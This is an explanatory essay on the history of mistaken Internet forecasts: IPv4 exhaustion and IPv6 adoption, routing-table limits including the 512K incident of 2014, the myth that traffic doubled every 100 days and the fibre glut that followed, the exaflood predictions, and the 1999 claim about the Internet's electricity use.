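The IETF had meant all this to be temporary. In the 1990s it designed IPv6, a new version of the protocol that uses 128 bits per address and so allows about 3.4 × 10^38 addresses. Stable IPv6 software was available by about 1998, but ten years later hardly anyone was using it.

The main technical obstacle is that a computer with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. The IETF's plan was for computers to run both versions until everyone had IPv6, after which networks could switch IPv4 off. Until then, each new computer would also need an IPv4 address, so the changeover would itself use up IPv4 addresses. Huston calculated in 2008 that even a five-year changeover would take 90 to 100 large blocks of them, but only 39 were left. The industry should have started while addresses were plentiful, but nobody had an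 urgent reason to pay for the changeover then.

Huston mostly blamed incentives. IPv6 would cost a provider money, and its existing customers wouldn't notice any difference. NAT cost the provider very little, because customers bought the home routers that ran it. A company that reported its profits every quarter could always put off IPv6. The choice was different for new companies such as India's Reliance Jio, which had no old network to protect and built its mobile service on IPv6.

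*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that Google's measurements first showed more than half of its users on IPv6 on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. The share was 73% in France and 72% in India, but 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower world figure of 42%, mainly because APNIC weights each country by its estimated number of Internet users.

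These figures count people who can use IPv6, and its share of traffic may be quite different. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, pointed out that IPv6 makes up only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. That figure is probably too low, because Google and other big content companies keep copies of popular videos inside providers' networks, as Jordi Palet noted in a comment on APNIC's article. A video then crosses the exchange only once, however many people watch it. By any of these measures, most networks will still need IPv4 for years.

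### The table that every router has to hold

Smaller blocks save addresses but can use more router memory, which is also scarce. Each network announces its blocks to its neighbours, which pass the announcements on, and a router at the core of the Internet keeps an entry in its routing table for every block announced. Gross and Almquist (1992), in *RFC 1380*, listed explosive growth of these tables alongside the two address shortages.

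The memory has to be fast, because on a line carrying 100 billion bits a second, a 900-byte packet arrives every 72 nanoseconds. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026) assumes that one read from memory takes 10 nanoseconds, and that finding an entry among a million by repeatedly halving the list takes about 20 reads. Each lookup would then take about 200 nanoseconds, nearly three times the gap between packets. Many fast routers therefore use a special memory that compares an address with every entry at once. This memory is among the most expensive parts of a router, and buyers have to decide years in advance how much they will need.

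CIDR was meant to help here too, since a provider can announce one large block that covers hundreds of customers. In March 1994 nobody knew how much it would help. The working group's curves pointed to a million entries within several years, and Li commented, "This is scary" (Bos, 1994, *Minutes of the Address Lifetime Expectations Working Group (ALE)*). The table did not reach a million entries until 2025.

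Communications of the ACM's *Internet Routing Failures Bring Architecture Changes Back to the Table* estimates that combining all the address blocks that could be combined would have cut the 2014 routing table by nearly half. But a customer that connects through two providers, in case one fails, needs its own entry, and networks also announce small pieces of their blocks separately to steer traffic onto particular lines. Each extra entry benefits the network that announces it, while other networks have to pay for the memory to store it. The address shortage seems to have added little to the table, which grew no faster after 2011 than before.

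On 12 August 2014 the routing table became too large for some routers. Certain older Cisco models could hold 512,000 IPv4 entries at their default settings, and most networks' tables already held about 500,000. Shortly before 8:00 UTC, Verizon accidentally announced thousands of small address blocks that it normally combined into larger ones. Toonk (2014), in *What caused today's Internet hiccup*, counted about 15,000 of them and saw the table peak at 515,000 entries. Huston (2014), in the ISP Column article *What's So Special about 512?*, counted 27,000 from another vantage point. Verizon withdrew the extra blocks within minutes.

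A router whose table overflows might ignore new entries and silently drop packets for those destinations, or fall back on much slower memory. At worst, it restarts, loads the same table and fails again. That is a collapse in the strict sense, but only for the networks that depend on that router. Toonk found that 2,587 networks had some kind of outage that day, against a daily average of 1,470. Aben, in *512K-mageddon?*, counted only networks that had vanished completely, and found about 140 out of 47,000 at the peak, compared with just over 50 normally. The damage was real, but newspaper reports that the Internet had collapsed were badly exaggerated.

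In May, Omar Santos of Cisco had warned customers about the threshold and explained how to raise it. The limit was a setting that divided the router's memory between IPv4 and IPv6, its intended replacement. Owners could move some of the IPv6 share to IPv4 and restart the router, a clear case of reallocation. They could also filter out entries they didn't need, at some risk of cutting off small networks.

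Huston's table crossed 512,000 again at midday, this time through ordinary growth, and nothing much happened. Each router sees a slightly different table, so ordinary growth pushes routers over the threshold on different days, whereas Verizon's mistake had pushed many over together. In 2019 operators worried again, this time about the table reaching 768,000 entries, or perhaps 786,432. RIPE Labs found disagreement in *768k day* (2019) about whether "k" meant 1,000 or 1,024. Finch (2019) reported in *Weekly Routing Table Report* that the table passed the higher figure that August "without any apparent routing failures".

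Huston had explained in 2014 that he wasn't alarmed about the long run because headroom was increasing. The IPv4 table was growing by about 10% a year, while the number of components on a chip was doubling about every 18 months, or growing by about 59% a year. Newer chips didn't help people who still owned routers from 2007, so the danger lay in old machines and in owners who put off replacing them.

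He also used a straight line to predict that the table would reach about 750,000 entries in 2019, and it began that year at 760,000. Ten years after making that prediction, he used a curve instead. Growth had almost stopped during 2023, and Huston (2024), in *BGP in 2023*, projected that the table would level off at 958,000 entries and then shrink. It had 1,050,000 by January 2026. As with the class C blocks in 1994, the projection was wrong because the curve extended a short-lived change into the future.

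### What the workarounds cost

The limit on the number of Internet addresses remained, but it turned out that not every device needed its own public address. Doing without one had drawbacks.

Behind NAT, a device can open a connection but can't normally receive one, because the router has no record of where to send an unexpected packet. This works well for reading websites but causes problems for programs that connect two users directly, whose developers have had to add intermediary servers and other workarounds. APNIC observes that services which couldn't work behind NAT are no longer used on the public Internet. The loss is hard to measure, since much of it consists of programs that nobody wrote. NAT also has some security benefit, because a device that strangers can't reach is harder to attack.

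The shortage also favours organisations that obtained addresses early. American organisations hold 44% of all allocated IPv4 addresses, or 4.67 per resident, compared with 0.03 in India. Older companies got their addresses from a registry when supplies were ample, while a new provider has to buy or rent them, or pay for equipment to share a few among many customers. Providers that introduce IPv6 usually have to run IPv4 as well. *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that large AI clusters can also use up their private IPv4 ranges before they run short of computing capacity or power.

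## Traffic forecasts: doubling every 100 days and the video flood of 2010

Forecasters who worried about running out of addresses knew how many the registries had handed out, but hardly anyone outside the big carriers knew how much traffic the Internet carried. In the late 1990s, much of the industry believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Companies buried far more optical fibre than anyone could use, and many of them went bankrupt.

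The estimate that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom that ran one of the Internet's largest networks. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, traced its first formal mention to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi. The white paper quoted Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist, who gave that estimate and expected demand to outstrip supply "for the foreseeable future".

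In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated in its introduction, as fact, that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It named UUNET only six pages later. The Associated Press then reported the figure with the attribution "the government said". Sidak's *The Failure of Good Intentions* lists Vice President Al Gore, two chairmen of the Federal Communications Commission and the BBC among those who repeated the claim. By late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, was citing a doubling every three or four months to financial analysts as proof that American fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

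### Sixteen million times

A year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days, so the claim implies annual growth of

2^3.65 ≈ 12.5

People often rounded 100 days to three months, which gives four doublings a year, or 16x.

The Commerce Department had reason to doubt the traffic figure. On the same page, it reported that the number of Internet users had grown about 2.5x, from fewer than 40 million in 1996 to more than 100 million at the end of 1997. If traffic grew 12.5x, traffic per user must have grown fivefold in little more than a year, mostly over the same slow telephone modems.

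In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T Labs, extended the calculation. He started from the end of 1994, when the US government last paid for the Internet's main network and measured its traffic. The network then carried about 15 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied this by nearly 17 million, to about 240 million terabytes a month. Shared among 500 million users, a generous estimate, that is 1.5 million bits per second each, day and night. Most users had modems that could manage at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

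CAIDA, a research group that studies Internet traffic, repeats this calculation in its presentation *what happened instead of measurement*. It uses a growth factor of 16 million and concludes that "the math just does not work out". Doubling every 100 days gives a factor of about 4 million, but traffic would still be more than ten times what the modems could carry.

Odlyzko also estimated the real traffic. The table compares his figures, from *Internet growth myths*, with what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the correct 1996 figure.

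| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The estimates are rough, because Internet companies kept their traffic secret and Odlyzko had to extrapolate from limited evidence. By "doubling each year" he meant annual growth of 70% to 150%. But an uncertainty of a factor of two hardly matters here, because a forecast of doubling every 100 days is more than 1,000 times too high after four years.

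The claim had once been roughly true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, as the Web brought in the public, and then growth fell back to its old rate. Part of the slowdown in 1997 came from a real shortage of routers and lines, so believers could reasonably argue that demand might still be exploding and that traffic would follow once there was room for it. Jack Grubman, an influential telecoms analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however big it is.

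Odlyzko tested this on the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. In late 1998 the link was so congested that it lost many packets. SWITCH tripled the link's capacity that December, from 8 to 24 million bits per second. Traffic jumped briefly, then returned to its usual growth rate, which averaged 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. Two more large upgrades in 2000 didn't change the trend either. One academic link can't represent the whole Internet, but pent-up demand should have appeared on a link that congested.

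### What UUNET was counting

O'Dell later explained that people had confused the traffic that customers put into the network, in bits per second, with the network's capacity, which UUNET measured by multiplying each line's speed by its length. O'Dell (2000), in *pretty cool paper re "myth of Internet growth numbers"*, agreed with Odlyzko that traffic was doubling every year. But he said that UUNET's capacity had to double about every four months to keep up, because any computer might suddenly connect to any other, and the lines had to be ready wherever the traffic went.

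For a while, UUNET's capacity did grow about that fast. According to the slides for O'Dell (2000), in *The future of the Internet*, UUNET's domestic network grew from the equivalent of 5,281 miles of line at 622 million bits per second in mid-1997 to 268,794 miles in mid-1999, doubling about every 130 days.

This gap can't have lasted long, though. If capacity grows 8x a year and traffic 2x, then each year the average bit has to travel four times as far, or the lines have to be a quarter as full, or some combination of the two. Odlyzko made the same point by working backwards from an assumed 250,000 units at UUNET at the end of 2000. He divided by eight for each year back to 1994 and got an eighth of a mile, but he divided once too often. Six years of 8x growth leaves about one mile. One mile at that speed is equivalent to about 400 miles of the 1.5-million-bit-per-second lines common in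 1994, which isn't enough for a single such line across the country.

People still disagree about what UUNET's managers meant. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a discussion on the network operators' mailing list, said that in these years they were nearly always talking about capacity, and only UUNET's. Jessica Yu, another participant, remembered the claim as being about UUNET's traffic and based on real measurements over some period. Others recalled a doubling every nine months. Odlyzko also found a 1998 exchange in which the engineer Bob Lucky asked UUNET's John Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, without either of them noticing.

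Confusion can't fully explain the claim. Inktomi had quoted O'Dell on traffic, and in September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that Internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years. WorldCom conceded in 2002 that traffic had rarely, if ever, grown that fast, but denied deliberately misleading anyone. Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's original designers and by then a WorldCom executive, called the figure "an honest characterization" of the demand from UUNET's customers.

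Many experienced engineers knew that the 100-day doubling was a myth but kept quiet. When Odlyzko asked them why in 2010, some said that they hadn't wanted to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others had found the myth useful because expansion budgets got less scrutiny when traffic was believed to be growing that fast. At AT&T, the managers of the Internet service were telling customers that Internet traffic grew 10x a year, while AT&T's own researchers were publishing a figure of 2x. Odlyzko persuaded the managers to stop. He expected them to be pleased, since AT&T's traffic was growing about 4x a year and it was therefore gaining market share. Many seemed disappointed, partly because appearing to lose market share had helped them get money from head office.

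### How much fibre was too much

Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* compares supply and demand on American long-distance networks between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Companies increased the length of long-distance fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data by sending many colours of light through it at once, each with its own stream. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

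Demand grew only 4x in four years, even though Internet traffic doubled annually, because the Internet was still a small part of the total. In 1997 it took up 10% of the bandwidth on long-distance networks. Telephone calls took 45% and were growing 10% a year, and private data lines took 45% and were growing 40%. Four years of growth at those rates gives

0.45 × 1.1^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.10 × 2^4 ≈ 4

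If the Internet had grown 12.5x a year, the last term alone would have been about 2,500. On that forecast, 500 times the capacity was only a fifth of what the country would need, so the builders seemed cautious. If they had known how fast demand was really growing, they could have met it on most existing routes with the new equipment, without burying more fibre.

A fivefold error in supply would have been small compared with the error in demand. The builders underestimated how much each fibre would carry, which made the glut worse, but they would have used the extra capacity if demand had grown as they expected. By the headroom formula, a 125-fold surplus lasts seven years if traffic doubles annually, but less than two if it grows 12.5-fold a year.

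Estimates of the glut vary with the date and the region. Dreazen cites an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that 2.7% of American fibre was in use in 2002. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reports that companies had spent $35 billion laying 100 million miles of fibre around the world in two years, and that 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* gives another TeleGeography estimate, that 10% of fibres carried traffic and that companies had equipped only 10% of the channels in those fibres, or 1% of the potential capacity of all the fibre.

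Dark fibre costs little to leave in the ground, but the companies had borrowed to lay it. Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, to about an eighth of their starting level. Odlyzko's *Internet evolution and misleading networking myths* reports that one transatlantic cable that had cost $850 million to build sold for $18 million in 2003. Communications of the ACM reports more than 60 bankruptcies in the industry. At a hearing in July 2002, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee said that telecoms had lost 317,777 jobs in 2001 and another 165,840 in the following six months (*Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, published 2006).

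The statistic was only one cause of all this. The wider stock market was also falling, and WorldCom had falsified its accounts by billions of dollars. Sidak, whom several telecoms companies had hired to analyse the fraud, puts much of the blame on WorldCom. He argues that its rivals had good reason to believe the company because it carried about 37% of Internet traffic and nobody else could see the data. That explains why rivals couldn't measure the growth themselves, but not why so few of them checked the claim by compounding the growth rate, which took only public figures and simple arithmetic.

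### The exaflood

The next alarm was about video. YouTube had opened in 2005, and by 2007 some forecasters expected an "exaflood" of traffic, measured in exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). In November 2007 the consultancy Nemertes Research published *The Internet Singularity, Delayed*. According to Government Technology's *User Demand for the Internet Could Outpace Network Capacity by 2010*, Nemertes estimated that closing the gap between demand and capacity would take about $137 billion of investment worldwide. The American share was $42 billion to $55 billion, on top of the $72 billion that providers already planned to spend.

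Nemertes predicted "brownouts" rather than a collapse, such as users having to try twice to confirm a purchase or waiting longer for a video. It expected the core of the Internet to cope, because the long-distance lines had been overbuilt during the boom. The congestion would be on the slower lines between homes and the core, which it compared to jammed local roads beside an empty freeway. Johna Till Johnson, the president of Nemertes, called the Internet "inherently self-protecting", because nobody can push more traffic onto it than it can handle. The more dramatic warning of "gridlock that could wreak havoc" came from Larry Irving of the Internet Innovation Alliance, a lobbying group that had bought the right to distribute the study.

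The forecasts of the time differed mainly in the rate of traffic growth they predicted. Odlyzko collected them in *The Exaflood* in 2008. By then he was at the University of Minnesota, tracking traffic around the world.

| Source | Annual growth | Growth from 2007 to 2010 | Growth from 2007 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemertes | About 100% | 8x | 32x |
| Bret Swanson and George Gilder, who warned of an exaflood | 55% | 3.7x | 8.9x |
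| Cisco, the largest maker of routers | 40% | 2.7x | 5.4x |
| Odlyzko's estimate of current growth | 50–60% | 3.4–4.1x | 7.6–10.5x |

The flood that Swanson and Gilder predicted was ordinary growth expressed in large units. Traffic that grows 55% a year will eventually reach an alarming number of exabytes. Only Nemertes assumed that growth would accelerate, and by 2012 its assumed rate produces three or four times as much traffic as the measured rate.

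Nemertes answered that it had modelled how much people would use if capacity were unlimited, and that measurements of existing traffic miss whatever a slow connection prevents. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test. Nemertes would have been right if traffic had grown 100% a year, and could say that the bottleneck had held traffic back if it grew 50%. The main harm it predicted is also hard to measure, because it was that innovation would slow and companies like the next Google or YouTube might never appear.

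Hong Kong offered a partial test. Its home connections were much faster than American ones, and its residents used about six times as much traffic per person. If slow lines were holding back a huge demand, growth should have stayed high where lines were fast. Instead, annual growth in Hong Kong fell from 122% in early 2005 to 61%, 30% and then 11% in early 2008. Given the sixfold gap in usage, Americans could certainly have done more with faster lines, but demand was limited even where lines were fast.

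Odlyzko did not rule out a flood of video. At the end of 2006 the average American watched about 40 gigabytes of television a month, by his rough estimate, and used 2 gigabytes of Internet traffic. Moving all that viewing online would have multiplied traffic about twentyfold. At a growth rate of 55% a year, that increase would take nearly seven years, and at 100% a little over four. The timing depended on how quickly people changed their habits, and he thought new technologies usually took about a decade to spread.

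In 2008 Nemertes issued a sequel that moved the predicted trouble towards 2012. Neither 2010 nor 2012 brought general brownouts, although many people had slow connections and video became the main use of the network. In August 2010 an engineer on the NANOG list put the growth of broadband traffic in Japan at about 50% a year. The lack of general brownouts counts against the 100% growth rate that the forecast date depended on. It doesn't refute Nemertes outright, because the warning was conditional and providers kept investing.

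### When growth pays for itself

Even a correct growth rate says little about whether a network can keep up, because equipment also gets cheaper. Odlyzko, in *Threats to the Internet*, proposed a simple test. If traffic grows by a fraction g each year and the cost of carrying a given amount falls by a fraction d, the total cost is multiplied every year by

(1 + g) × (1 − d)

If traffic grows 50% a year and unit cost falls 33%, total cost is multiplied each year by 1.5 × 0.67, or almost exactly 1, so providers could carry the extra traffic for the same money. At Cisco's 40% growth rate, their costs would fall by about 6% a year. Only the Nemertes growth rate of 100% called for a large increase in spending, with costs rising 34% a year and more than quadrupling in five years.

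Odlyzko's test works best for long-distance lines, where new equipment can multiply what an existing fibre carries, so it is a good answer to people who feared for the core of the Internet. It is a weaker answer to Nemertes, which was worried about the lines to people's homes. Much of the cost of those lines is digging and labour, and there is no reason to expect this to fall by a third every year. Odlyzko had calculated in 2002 that the backbone accounted for only about $2 billion of a $15 billion market for Internet connections, and that almost all of the cost was at the edges.

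Odlyzko concluded from the flat costs that the industry should fear too little traffic, which was an unusual view. In a competitive market, flat costs mean flat revenues, and if growth fell to Hong Kong's level, the carriers and their suppliers would shrink. He thought they should look for ways to encourage traffic instead of limiting it.

Most of these forecasts served the interests of the people who made them. UUNET sold bandwidth, and Chan remarked in *Uunet's John Sidgmore preaches his technological gospel to Yvonne Chan* that it stood to gain enormously from the growth Sidgmore was advertising. Grubman was promoting the shares of the companies that would carry the traffic. Larry Roberts, who had helped create the ARPANET, argued that traffic was growing 100% a year and that routers couldn't keep up, while promoting a new approach to routing. Nemertes had equipment makers and Internet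 providers among its clients.

The exaflood also became an argument about *net neutrality*, the principle that Internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Odlyzko had pointed out in the earlier debate that if demand outran supply, someone would have to ration access through prices and priorities. A forecast of shortage therefore helped providers that wanted to manage traffic or charge websites for better delivery, and the Alliance used the study to call for the right "tax, commercial and policy environment". Websites and campaigners who opposed such charges benefited from forecasts of plenty. Knowing who benefits from a forecast is a reason to check it, but doesn't settle whether it is right. Cisco, for example, would have sold more routers in an exaflood, but its study gave the lowest growth rate in the table.

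Around 2010, optical engineers began to warn about a physical limit on supply. A fibre carries more data if the signal is stronger relative to the noise, but intense light changes how the glass transmits it and distorts the signal, so beyond a certain power, more light makes transmission worse. Each generation of equipment had come closer to this limit, and some engineers predicted a "capacity crunch". But the limit applies to a single fibre, and a cable can hold many. Cable builders responded by putting more fibres side by side, and on land many operators could start using spare ones. This keeps capacity growing but gives up some of the savings, because doubling the number of fibres also means buying more amplifiers and other equipment. If unit costs fall by only 15% a year instead of 33%, traffic growth of 50% raises the total bill by more than a quarter every year.

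## The 1999 claim that the Internet would need half of US electricity

The belief that web traffic was doubling every three months also reached the electricity industry. On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by its columnist Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills, who repeated the traffic figure and concluded that the country would need far more power. They estimated that the Internet used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about 8% of American electricity, and that all computing used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that "half of the electric grid" would be powering the digital economy "within the next decade". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the long argument it started between Mills and Lovins, an energy analyst. Berkeley Lab (2001) gives the horizon in Mills's underlying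 report as two decades, but the forecast was far too high for either date.

Mills had written that report, *The Internet Begins with Coal*, for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, a coal group. He was also the society's science adviser. In February 2000 he told a House subcommittee that growing demand for electricity would conflict with policies to reduce coal use inspired by the Kyoto climate treaty. His main critics worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and had funding from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran a programme to make computers more efficient. Both sides had a stake in the answer, but most of the dispute was about quantities that could be checked with a power meter.

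### Power, number and hours

Mills estimated the electricity used by each kind of equipment as

number of devices × power of each × hours of use

His largest item was 33,000 mainframe computers at big Internet companies. Running all year at 250 kilowatts each, they would use 72 TWh. In December 1999, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues went through his eight categories in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* and replaced the assumptions they could check.

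| Category | Mills (TWh a year) | Corrected (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large Internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | 0.3 kW each, not 1.5, and a fifth as many |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | A phone company's figure for electricity per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts, not 1,000, and mostly fewer hours |
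| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | The same |
| Routers on the Internet | 16 | 4.8 | 300 watts, not 1,000 |
| Routers in local and private networks | 8 | 0.4 | 50 watts, not 1,000 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per PC, not about 1,500 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

Mills had assumed that each mainframe used 250 kilowatts, half for the machine and half for cooling. The laboratory's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kilowatts. Mills's own example of a modern mainframe, an IBM model, drew about 3.2 kilowatts. Koomey's team multiplied that by four to allow for attached equipment, then added 50% for cooling, for a total of 19.2 kilowatts.

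Mills overestimated the number of web servers because his source had counted web *sites*, and one machine can host dozens of them. The team assumed five sites per machine, which they thought was probably too few. Mills replied that a Netcraft survey confirmed his figure of 4 million servers, but Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, pointed out that Netcraft counted every domain name as a separate server.

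For PCs, Mills assumed 1,000 watts, including accessories and some unspecified network equipment, for 12 hours a week. That comes to 624 kilowatt-hours a year, which appeared in the *Forbes* article as "about 1,000". Berkeley Lab measured a recent PC and its monitor at 135 watts. Mills's 12 hours a week came from the highest survey available, while others found that people spent about two hours a week online, so Koomey's team used the midpoint of seven.

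Most of the overestimate came from the power figures. Correcting only the electricity used per device and per PC manufactured lowers the total from 295 TWh to about 47 TWh. Errors in the number of servers and the hours of PC use account for the remaining 11 TWh of the overestimate. Some of the error may have been innocent, since the power rating on a computer's label is a maximum, and actual use is typically a third to a half of it. But that can't explain errors by a factor of five or ten, and all eight errors went in the same direction. Koomey accused Mills of making them wilfully.

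Mills had a better defence on PCs than on mainframes. He argued that many people left their computers on for 50 hours a week or more, and he was right that 50 hours at 200 to 300 watts uses about as much electricity as 12 hours at 1,000 watts. Koomey objected that Mills had set out to count electricity "associated with the Internet", and a computer left on while its owner writes letters isn't using the Internet. But if the owner bought the computer partly to go online, there is no correct way to decide how much of its electricity to attribute to the Internet.

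### What share did computers really use?

The corrected total of 36 TWh was about 1% of American electricity. Mills asked whether he could quote the laboratory as believing that the Internet used 1%, and Koomey refused. Mills complained, reasonably at the time, that his critics were attacking his estimate without offering their own. Koomey answered that this was a bad question, and that researchers should count all computing and office equipment, whatever people used it for. That total would also be an upper limit on the Internet's share.

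His team finished such a count in June 2000. Office equipment, including copiers and fax machines, used 71 TWh a year, network equipment used 3 TWh, and telephone exchanges used 12 TWh. Together they used 2.6% of American electricity, or 3.2% after adding a generous estimate for manufacturing. Mills's figure of 13% was four times too high. In *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) traced part of the error to Mills's misreading of one of Koomey's articles. The misreading led Mills to add five percentage points to his 8% estimate for the Internet.

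National statistics were enough to show that something was wrong. Mills told Lovins that his model put computers at about 6% of American electricity in 1995. Electricity sales grew 2.1% a year after that, so if the national total was 100 units in 1995, it was about 109 in 1999. A rise in computing from 6% to 13% would have taken it from 6 units to 14. If both figures cover the same equipment, computers took eight of the nine units of growth, leaving only one for four years of new houses, factories and air conditioners in a booming economy. Sales growth also slowed just as the Internet took off, from 2.6% a year in the decade before 1995 to 2.1% afterward.

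### From 13% to half

The forecast got less scrutiny than the estimate, and Koomey and Kawamoto's memo didn't discuss it. Koomey and colleagues tested it in 2002 by working out what it would take for computing to go from 13% of American electricity in 1999 to 50% in 2010. Under the government's forecast for total demand, computing would have to grow almost 15% a year. All other uses would have to shrink by a third, while the number of households rose 12% and industrial output rose 32%. They also tried total growth of 3.5% a year, in line with what Mills expected. Computing then had to grow 17% a year and other uses still had to fall by more than 15%, and Mills hadn't predicted savings like these.

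An error in the starting point shifts a forecast's date more when growth is slow. At 15% a year, which is slower than the growth in the traffic forecasts, a fourfold error about present use moves the date by ln 4 / ln 1.15, or about ten years, which was the whole length of the forecast. Starting from the corrected 3.2%, computing's share of electricity would have had to grow about 30% a year to reach half by 2010.

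Mills argued that electricity use was growing fast because Americans had bought more than $1 trillion of computing and communications hardware in three years, all of which needed electricity. But new equipment often replaced machines that used more power. Spending on mainframes had risen over ten years while the power each one used had fallen by more than half. The manager of a Californian telephone exchange told Koomey that its data traffic was doubling or quadrupling every year, yet the exchange's electricity use hadn't grown in five years.

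The numbers spread anyway. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, an article in *American Scientist*, looked for the origin of the 8% figure and traced every source back to Huber and Mills. Bryce reported in *Interactive Week* that George W. Bush repeated the figure in a campaign speech on energy in Michigan. Koomey and colleagues found five reports by major investment banks that cited the *Forbes* numbers with little or no sign that anyone disputed them. A large manufacturer of generators considered changing its strategy, but became more cautious after seeing the measurements. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025), which uses the episode as a warning about forecasts of AI's power needs, claims that the industry went on to build hundreds of unneeded power plants. It's hard to know how many of them to blame on the *Forbes* article, since California's electricity crisis was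 also frightening investors at the time.

By 2010, data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials. That figure excludes the PCs in homes and offices, but no plausible estimate of their use would bring the total near half.

### Six times the computing for 6% more electricity

Forecasters made a similar mistake in the following decade. There were no official statistics on data centres' electricity use, and detailed counts of equipment were rare and slow to produce, so some analysts scaled up old counts in line with Internet traffic or investment. Masanet and Lei (2020) report in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that some of these extrapolations suggested that data centres' energy use had doubled since 2010.

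Eric Masanet and colleagues, including Koomey, published a new count in *Science* in February 2020, which found that the world's data centres had used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Koomey (2020) reports in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that, over the same period, Internet traffic through data centres rose 11-fold and storage capacity 26-fold. The number of *compute instances*, roughly the separate virtual computers running on the physical ones, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

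Odlyzko's test for the cost of traffic also works for electricity. Compute instances grew about 26% a year, and the electricity each one used fell about 20% a year, so total use was multiplied each year by

1.26 × 0.80 ≈ 1.01

Better chips, shared servers and more efficient buildings made this possible. In 2010 many servers ran one application and sat idle much of the time. *Virtualisation* software lets one machine run many applications as if each had its own computer, so companies needed few extra machines. The number of physical servers rose only 30%, and each did five times as much work. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to huge sites run by firms such as Google and Amazon. These sites wasted less electricity on cooling, so the ratio of a data centre's total electricity to the electricity that reaches its computing equipment fell by 25%.

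Those two changes almost explain the result. If the equipment per server had used the same electricity in both years, 30% more servers would have used 30% more, and more efficient buildings would have brought the total back to 1.3 × 0.75, or about 0.98 times its starting level. The calculation also depends on better chips, because a server could do five times as much work on roughly the same power only if its processor did more work per watt. Storage improved even faster, using almost ten times less energy per unit of data.

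Some of these savings can't be repeated. A server that is idle 90% of the time can take on much more work, but only until it is full. A company can move out of its inefficient server room only once. The ratio for buildings can't fall below 1, where all the electricity goes to computing. According to Lovins, large data centres in 2024 used on average 56 units of electricity on cooling for every 100 used by servers, down from 150 in 2007. Eliminating that cooling would save 36%, about as much as slowing the growth of computing by two years. Chips and software can keep improving, but only if engineers keep finding new ways to improve them.

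Total electricity use stayed flat because a rapid fall in electricity per instance offset rapid growth in computing. If the electricity per instance had fallen by 10% a year instead of 20%, total use would have grown 13% a year and doubled in under six years. Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures* quotes the engineer Dale Sartor, who credited most of the gains to the shift towards big operators and thought efficiency would not keep up for much longer. Masanet's team estimated that the remaining savings could absorb one more doubling of computing, which would take about three years at the pace of 2010 to 2018. Masanet and Lei also warned in March 2020 that demand from AI might outrun the savings later in the decade.

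### What Huber and Mills got right

Mills told Congress that the Internet used a lot of electricity and would use more. He was right about the growth, although it took a long time to show. By Lovins's figures, data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, more than double their share in 2010. Mills was also right that efficiency doesn't guarantee lower consumption. He reminded the subcommittee that experts in 1980 and 1981 had predicted little growth in demand for electricity because appliances were getting more efficient and most homes already had them. Demand then grew by nearly 60%.

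*Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (Mills, 2025) went further, arguing that efficiency is why data centres use so much power. A smartphone as inefficient as a computer from 1984 would use more electricity than an office building, so nobody would own one. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that better steam engines had increased the use of coal. It's a good argument against assuming that efficiency will solve the problem, but it can't be used to predict how much demand will grow. From 2010 to 2018, new uses for cheap computing roughly cancelled the energy savings.

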